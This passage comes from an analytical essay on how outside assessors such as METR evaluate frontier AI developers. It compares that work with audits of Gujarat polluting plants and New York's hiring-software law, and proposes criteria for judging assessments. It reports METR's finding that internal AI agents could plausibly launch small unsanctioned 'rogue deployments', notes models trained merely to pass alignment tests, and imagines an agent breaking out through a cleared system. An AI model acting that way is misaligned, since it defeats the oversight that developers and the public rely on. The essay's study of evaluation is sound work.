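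Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public statements. Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee assigned to brief an assessor could break a confidentiality rule while trying to do that job well. Whoever is right, employees who don't know which disclosure got a colleague fired have a reason to tell later assessors less.

Clear written permission would help. Anthropic tells its staff which categories to withhold and encourages them to share the rest. OpenAI's approved list may also reassure the people on it that they are allowed to talk, but it doesn't help anyone else. The three researchers saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and argued that the terms made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted.

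### What trade secrecy justifies

Developers have good reason to fear leaks, because the most knowledgeable assessors often work with several rivals at once. Information about training can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging risk. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this was a key sticking point between companies and evaluators.

Assessors can reduce the risk of leaks by limiting who has confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company is developing it, and they refer to it by codename. If these precautions work, a developer has less reason to keep information from the assessor, though it may still want that information kept from the public.

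On paper, the October terms for METR's embedded team let Anthropic redact only fixed categories of information, while the terms for METR's November review of the August risk report let it redact anything non-public. How much difference this makes depends on whether the fixed categories include training methods and computing power, which Anthropic regards as commercially sensitive.

The embedded team has an explicit right to dispute redactions in public. This matters because a company that misuses trade secrecy to remove an embarrassing fact risks a public accusation, even though the fact stays hidden.

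Some people doubt that trusted assessors with private evidence are enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. If a company reports good scores on alignment tests, for example, it is hard to know whether training merely taught the model to do well on those tests.

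A comparison with accounting supports her point. A financial auditor can inspect private records and publish only a short opinion, because readers can look up the standards behind it. An AI assessor who writes that the risk is low is still helping to decide what "low" means and what evidence would justify it. Other researchers can't improve those judgements if they never see the evidence. This is a strong argument for publishing results and test methods, but a weaker one for publishing details that would help a rival train a more dangerous model.

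### A record that companies can leave

In the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR gave developers a stronger way to avoid bad news than redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI.

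METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. The public report concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not to make them very hard to stop.

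METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any company could have withdrawn silently, for any reason, before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore have read METR's private report about it and then withdrawn. The public report names four participants, but readers cannot tell whether another company began the process and withdrew.

Published results can be biased if developers are able to withdraw before an unfavourable report is released. If 20 of 100 developers have a serious problem, and assessors have a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, they will report a serious problem at 16 developers, correctly at 12 and wrongly at four. The other 84 will receive favourable reports. If three quarters of the 16 then withdraw, the public will see 84 favourable reports and four unfavourable ones. The unfavourable share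 will have fallen from 16% to about 4.5%, even though no report was falsified.

Each favourable report is as strong a piece of evidence as before, because the withdrawals removed only unfavourable ones. But the public gets a less accurate picture of developers overall and learns less about the 12 that withdrew. On these figures, nine of those 12 have a serious problem, so anyone who knew that a developer had withdrawn should estimate a 75% chance that it has one. If the withdrawals are secret, the public can't distinguish the 12 from developers that nobody has assessed.

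Announcing an evaluation publicly at the start largely solves the problem of withheld reports. Anthropic and OpenAI both named their assessors before the work was finished, so people can ask what happened if a report never appears. Companies can still influence what gets reported by choosing which assessors and questions to accept.

Selection can also affect what an assessor is willing to write. METR let companies redact or anonymise information about themselves, and noted this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sent them a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval, and made minor edits in response. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR said that its need for good working relationships had influenced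 the pilot's design and some of these decisions.

METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good editing. But METR describes such restraint only for unflattering claims, and applying the same threshold to flattering ones would have been fairer. A reader's comment under the report gave this reason: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The report also put less pressure on any single company because it didn't compare them, whereas the facial analysis audit showed each company its error rate next to its competitors'.

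### Polluting plants in Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator tested a different system on 473 plants.

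The researchers randomly put about half of the plants under new rules, and the rest continued as before. They assigned each plant in the first group an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to pay for proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random share of the measurements, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

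The old system was close to useless. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Out of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and at least 52 of those were breaking the limit, even if every reported violation was real. The violation rate was therefore at least 56% among plants with a clean report, compared with 59% among all plants.

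Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that actually broke the limit. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same audit firms under both systems, so the firms were reporting more truthfully where the rules rewarded it, rather than becoming more honest in general.

Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount relative to the large differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations, since honest reports put those plants at the greatest risk.

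Because the researchers randomised the plants, they could measure the effect of the changes directly, which nobody has managed for an AI assessment. But they introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central fund or the repeat measurements.

### How AI assessment compares

AI assessors are not assigned at random. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors, and OpenAI often approves the individuals as well. Random assignment would be difficult because few organisations are qualified, and some of those specialise in a single risk. A government body could still pick at random from a short list of assessors who had already passed security checks, and companies could object to a choice only for a stated conflict of interest.

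Central payment exists only in part. METR takes no fee that a developer could threaten to withhold, but it can't do its most valuable work without the developers' consent. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant's business could still measure the smoke at another, whereas an AI assessor that upsets two or three developers may have almost nobody left to assess. Commercial assessors such as Accenture also have ordinary business interests.

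Nobody routinely sends a second team to repeat a randomly chosen part of an assessor's work. OpenAI may come close to this by accident, because Apollo will examine whether training encouraged subversion while METR searches the largest training run for misbehaviour. If both examine the same run, each can find something the other missed. The comparison will be useful only if they work separately and publish enough for others to compare their results.

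Nobody can pay AI assessors for accuracy on real models, because nobody knows the right answer. Planting faults in models would make this possible for part of their work. Gujarat's engineers could put an instrument in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but there is no similar instrument for a model's hidden aims, and no agreed limit.

The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them. Some public bodies do have legal powers over AI developers. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would never show an assessor, but it usually begins after the harm has occurred.

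The results from Gujarat don't imply that AI assessors are falsifying their reports. METR has published criticism that its hosts would surely have preferred to avoid, and nothing in the public record resembles auditors inventing readings just below a limit. The size of the effect in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to what the same reforms would achieve in AI evaluation. The experiment is more relevant to the mandatory audits that begin in Illinois in 2028, because developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as the plants did under the old system. The law's independence rules do not stop a developer that dislikes its auditor from hiring another the following year.

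## Criteria for judging an arrangement effective

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, an audit law under which companies hire their own auditors. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may not use such software unless an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

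The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. In American practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Only an assessment's outcomes show whether it was worth doing. These are the decisions that change because of it and the harm that people avoid as a result. Developers mostly announce inputs, such as access, expertise and time, because they can promise them in advance. Outputs, which are reports and recommendations, are the easiest to count.

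For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour per employer looking for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They checked 391 employers and found audits posted by 18 and notices by 13. These figures can't establish how many employers broke the law, because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a violation from an exemption. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, which depends partly on how much weight they give its scores. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

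The audits that employers published look excellent, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, score below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began. Employers have a motive to withhold low ratios because the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

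One employer told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York because of the law. The law changed the employer's decision, which is an outcome, but produced no output because nobody wrote a report. The decision may have protected applicants from biased software, or the employer may just have wanted to avoid an audit.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits. The total doesn't show whether hiring had become fairer. Counting assessments of AI developers has the same problem. A tally would list METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic as favourable, although METR found the company's evidence inadequate and agreed with its conclusion for other reasons.

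New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

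The most useful figure comes from having a second reviewer check the same work. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller found 17 potential problems among the same companies. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city detected about 6% of them. Some of the 17 may not be violations, but even if 12 were not, the city would still have missed four of the remaining five.

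Illinois has closed one of these loopholes for AI developers. Its law applies to developers above fixed levels of revenue and computing power, so a large developer can't easily declare itself exempt. But, like New York City, Illinois requires an audit without setting a standard the result must meet.

### Eight criteria

The table lists eight criteria for judging an assessment framework. For each criterion, it gives an observation that would count for the framework, one that would count against it, and a way a developer or assessor could game the criterion.

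| Criterion | Counts for it | Counts against it | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured detection rate | The assessor finds most of the faults that a referee has planted | A serious problem comes to light in something the assessor had cleared | Plant easy faults, or tip off the assessor |
| Few false alarms | The assessor clears the sound models in a planted-fault test | Retests repeatedly fail to confirm its findings | Hedge every verdict so that none can be wrong |
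| Timeliness | The finding arrives before the decision it bears on | The developer has moved on to a stronger model by then | Start the clock late, or rush out a shallow report |
| Freedom to report | The assessor has published a finding that hurt the developer | An announced assessment never leads to a report | Permit harsh criticism, but only on minor questions |
| Response in proportion to the finding | The developer gives up something it valued, and the remedy fits the cause | The developer rewords its report when the fault is in the model | Add spare weeks to the schedule, then announce a delay |
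| Verified fixes | An outsider repeats the old test and runs a new one on the version in use | Only the developer has retested | Train the model to pass the known test |
| Counterfactual effect | The developer departs from a plan it recorded before the assessment | Dated records show the repair was already under way | Record an extreme plan, then retreat to the real one |
| Evidence outsiders can check | Other researchers can repeat a key result or form their own view of the data | The conclusion depends mostly on redacted evidence | Publish plenty of harmless data and withhold the decisive part |

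Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a framework that does well on everything except detection will still leave most problems in place. The last criterion is different because an assessment could work well in secret, but outsiders would have no good reason to believe that it did without evidence to check.

Hedging is hard to spot because honest assessors also hedge. METR wrote that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. That was a fair description of the evidence, but no later discovery could prove it wrong. An assessor who gives a probability can be wrong by a measurable amount. One common measure is the Brier score, the average of

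(stated probability − truth)²

where the truth is 1 if the model has a serious problem and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that a referee plants faults in one model out of five. An assessor who learns nothing and answers "20%" every time scores

0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16

Someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. An assessor has to score below 0.16 to show any knowledge of the individual models. Confident false accusations are also penalized heavily, since giving a sound model a 90% probability of being faulty scores 0.81. The score works only if someone eventually learns the truth, so it suits planted faults much better than questions such as whether a company's overall risk is low.

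Counterfactual effect is the hardest criterion to meet. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company probably lost a large part of a several-month lead by waiting. He presented the delay as Anthropic's own choice and as evidence that it makes real sacrifices for safety. If an assessor had published a warning about the models' hacking skills in March, the same delay would have looked like a success for external assessment.

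A developer could make such claims testable by giving a referee a sealed copy of its release plan before the assessor starts. The plan would list the intended release date, the safeguards, and any known faults, with the date by which the developer means to fix each one. After the developer makes its decision, the referee would publish how it differs from the plan. A developer might put an unrealistically early date in the plan so that it could later appear to delay the release in response to the assessment. The referee would therefore also need to compare the plan with evidence that is expensive to fake, such as computing capacity reserved for the launch.

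### What 83 days means

Anthropic published its August risk report on 14 August 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that day. METR's review of the section on misalignment came out 67 days later, and its review of the section on automated research 83 days later. METR's other reviews and assessments give some idea of what is usual:

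| Assessment by METR | Clock starts | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Report published, 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 0 |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Version of 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 |
| Four developers' internal models | Assessment window closed, 16 March 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 64 |
| August report, misalignment | Report published, 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 |
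| August report, automated research | Report published, 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 |

The zero in the top row shows how much the measured delay depends on the starting date. Bowman and colleagues released their report and METR's review together, so readers didn't have to wait for the review. But the report was about models in use that summer, and readers had waited months for both documents. The 29 days that METR (2026) took to review the Opus 4.6 report are also counted from the date on the report, while the 64 days for METR's study of four developers are counted from the end of the period it examined.

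Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE. On a three-month schedule, the next report would have been due on 14 November, nine days after METR's second review. Readers who waited for that outside review would have had little time to use it before the report it covered was out of date.

Both of METR's verdicts on the level of risk were about models that Anthropic had already surpassed. Anthropic described its models as they stood on 15 July, 97 days before METR's first review and 113 days before the second. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training two more models in that time, one in August or September and the other in September or October.

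How much this matters depends on how far the models were from being dangerous. Say that an assessor calls a model safe because it is seven months of progress short of some dangerous ability, measured at the developer's old pace. If the developer now works s times as fast, that margin lasts

7 ÷ s months

With METR's estimate of 1.9 for s, the seven-month margin shrinks to about 112 days, so a verdict based on evidence 113 days old would have expired the day before publication. The margin would be about 142 days at the low end of METR's interval (1.5) and about 76 at the high end (2.8). These figures are rough because METR measured progress on benchmarks, and a dangerous ability may arrive sooner or later than benchmark scores suggest. METR reduced the problem in this case by publishing newer evidence about October on the same day as its verdict about July.

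Some findings stay useful much longer than others. If an assessor discovers that on-call staff ignore a certain kind of alarm, that finding holds until the company changes its procedures, however many models it trains. A verdict that depends on what a model can't do goes out of date quickly. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic about misalignment mainly because of what the model couldn't do, and they sensibly limited their agreement to July 2026. They could also have set an expiry condition, such as the completion of any model that scores clearly higher on Anthropic's capability index. The verdict might then have expired before they published it.

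Assessors should also report both the date the developer received their findings and the date of publication, as METR did in the spring. Anthropic had METR's list of disagreements 44 days before the public saw the review, so it could have acted on them before any reader could ask whether it had. The earlier date matters for decisions inside the company, but investors, customers and legislators have to wait for publication.

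Thoroughness explains only part of the delay. The misalignment review relied on a single document from Anthropic, yet it was only 16 days quicker than the review of automated research, which drew on 11 weeks of work with internal data. Much of the wait may come from scarce staff and from the developer's check before publication. If so, more assessors and a fixed deadline for redactions would save time without making the work less thorough.

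### What published proposals would measure

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal. Miles Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, led the work, and the co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The proposal is therefore partly the field's own view of how its work should be judged, although the co-authors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

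Brundage and colleagues centre their proposal on four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the organisation. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would involve more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any material deception by the company.

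The scale would stop people from treating a week of prompting and a six-month investigation as the same kind of evidence. But it classifies audits by how auditors do them, and nobody has yet measured how many more problems an auditor finds at level 2 than at level 1. More access should help, but in the AuditBench experiments some tools for reading a model's internals made the assessing agent slightly worse on the harder models. Testing auditors at each level on models with planted faults would show how many more faults they find with the extra access.

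Brundage and colleagues also set out eight principles, covering matters such as scope, access, independence, rigour and clear reporting. These mostly concern an audit's inputs and outputs, so an auditor could follow all eight and the company could still ignore every finding. The proposal is stronger on who should check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for independent analysis of audit quality and for an "auditor of auditors" with power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Such a body would be well suited to running planted-fault tests. They also warn that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise, which fairly describes much of what happened under Local Law 144.

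With its October 2026 proposal, METR aims instead to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI. It asks developers for private interviews with staff and timely publication.

The two proposals agree on the need for deep access but differ over who has to be convinced. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. They think many details should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so the public would trust an accredited auditor's conclusion much as investors trust an accountant's. If the public is the main audience, a conclusion without its evidence is only a partial success. A board member with METR's full report could judge its estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but the public can't, because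 Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

### Whether it is too early to verify anything

Both proposals may be partly premature if, as Cotra argues, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. She adds that no company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions. Even a perfectly candid company could not state the risk for the next few months with much confidence, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become far more capable.

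She concludes that outsiders should spend less effort confirming companies' arguments and more on producing evidence. An investigator would start from a hypothesis about the risk and look for many ways to test it, as a scientist would, then publish as much of the data as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigator not to lie, but they could disagree with the interpretation.

Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Developers would learn from each other's safety work, which they rarely share in private because the law and their rivalry make it awkward. Scientists outside the companies, who could suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less from speed, could help write the standards. And people could judge the assessors, so a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. She offers the investigation of the Hugging Face attack,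 which she co-wrote, as an example of how much can be published under real constraints. The report included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

The best reply is that companies already make some claims that are precise enough to check. METR compared Anthropic's August statement about the pace of its research with the private figures and concluded that the statement understated the acceleration. That comparison did not require a settled science of catastrophe. The share of agents that OpenAI monitors is also a matter of fact, and so is whether a model has attempted sabotage during internal use. Verification may also lead companies to make the precise claims that Cotra finds missing, because a company that expects someone to check its claims has a reason to write them carefully.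 Developers will keep deciding whether to release models while the science matures, so refusing to verify anything until then would leave those decisions to the companies alone.

The same example also supports Cotra's view. Even with the private data, METR and Anthropic could not determine whether the company had crossed its threshold. A dozen confirmed facts about monitoring and benchmarks do not establish that a model is safe. People may also wrongly take "verified" to mean that the whole question is settled, just as a job applicant might take a published bias audit to mean that the software is fair.

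So verification makes sense now for narrow claims that could turn out to be false, and an assessor should present any verdict on overall risk as a judgement, along with the evidence for it. There is a limit to how much of that evidence should be published, because developers can learn from each other's reports, which is the first benefit Cotra names. This is welcome when the reports cover how to monitor agents, but Anthropic fears it when they cover how to speed up research.

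### Two invented arrangements

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have their own outside assessor. Over two years, Alder's assessor publishes twenty reports, all favourable, and Alder never changes a decision. Birch's assessor publishes three. One warns that a new model is dangerously good at hacking, and Birch delays the release by six weeks. Another describes a gap in Birch's monitoring. Birch repairs it, and the assessor confirms the repair with both the old test and a new one. The third is favourable.

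On these facts, Birch has the better arrangement. Its assessor was twice free to publish bad news, Birch appears to have given up six weeks of sales, and at least one repair works. Alder has seventeen more reports but no evidence on any of those points. This doesn't prove Alder's arrangement is bad, since an excellent assessor would also write favourable reports about sound models.

A planted-fault test could reverse the ranking. Suppose a referee gives each assessor ten faulty models and ten sound ones. Alder's assessor flags nine of the faulty models and none of the sound ones. Birch's flags four of each, so its warning about the new model was not evidence of a fault, and Birch probably delayed its release unnecessarily. The monitoring repair still counts because the retest confirmed it.

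If one in five of Alder's models had a serious problem, an assessor with a detection rate of 90% and no false alarms would have only about a 2% chance of returning twenty favourable reports in a row. The more likely explanation for Alder's twenty favourable reports is now that its models seldom have serious problems. Twenty test models are too few to measure either assessor's rates exactly, but the gap between the two assessors is large.

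Alder's records might also show why no decision ever changed. Perhaps its engineers twice postponed a release a month before the assessor arrived, and wrote in dated messages that the assessor was bound to find a fault in it. The arrangement would then have had a large effect that does not appear in any of the twenty reports. If the messages instead show that managers steered the assessor away from the riskiest models, the favourable reports deserve even less credit than they first seemed to.

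Birch's sealed plan matters as much, because it may show that the data centre for the launch was going to be six weeks late anyway. If so, Birch gave up nothing by delaying the launch, and the delay is not evidence of how it treats bad news. If Birch's assessor began nine engagements and published only three reports, the public needs to know what happened to the other six, since Birch may have allowed publication only of problems it was willing to fix.

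Later events can also overturn a good test result. If one of Alder's agents broke out through a system that the assessor had cleared in five separate reports, this would confirm that the assessor had missed a real fault. It would also show that the assessor had made the same mistake in all five reports, and that the planted faults had not exposed it. Birch might then rank ahead again, though with only one proven repair.
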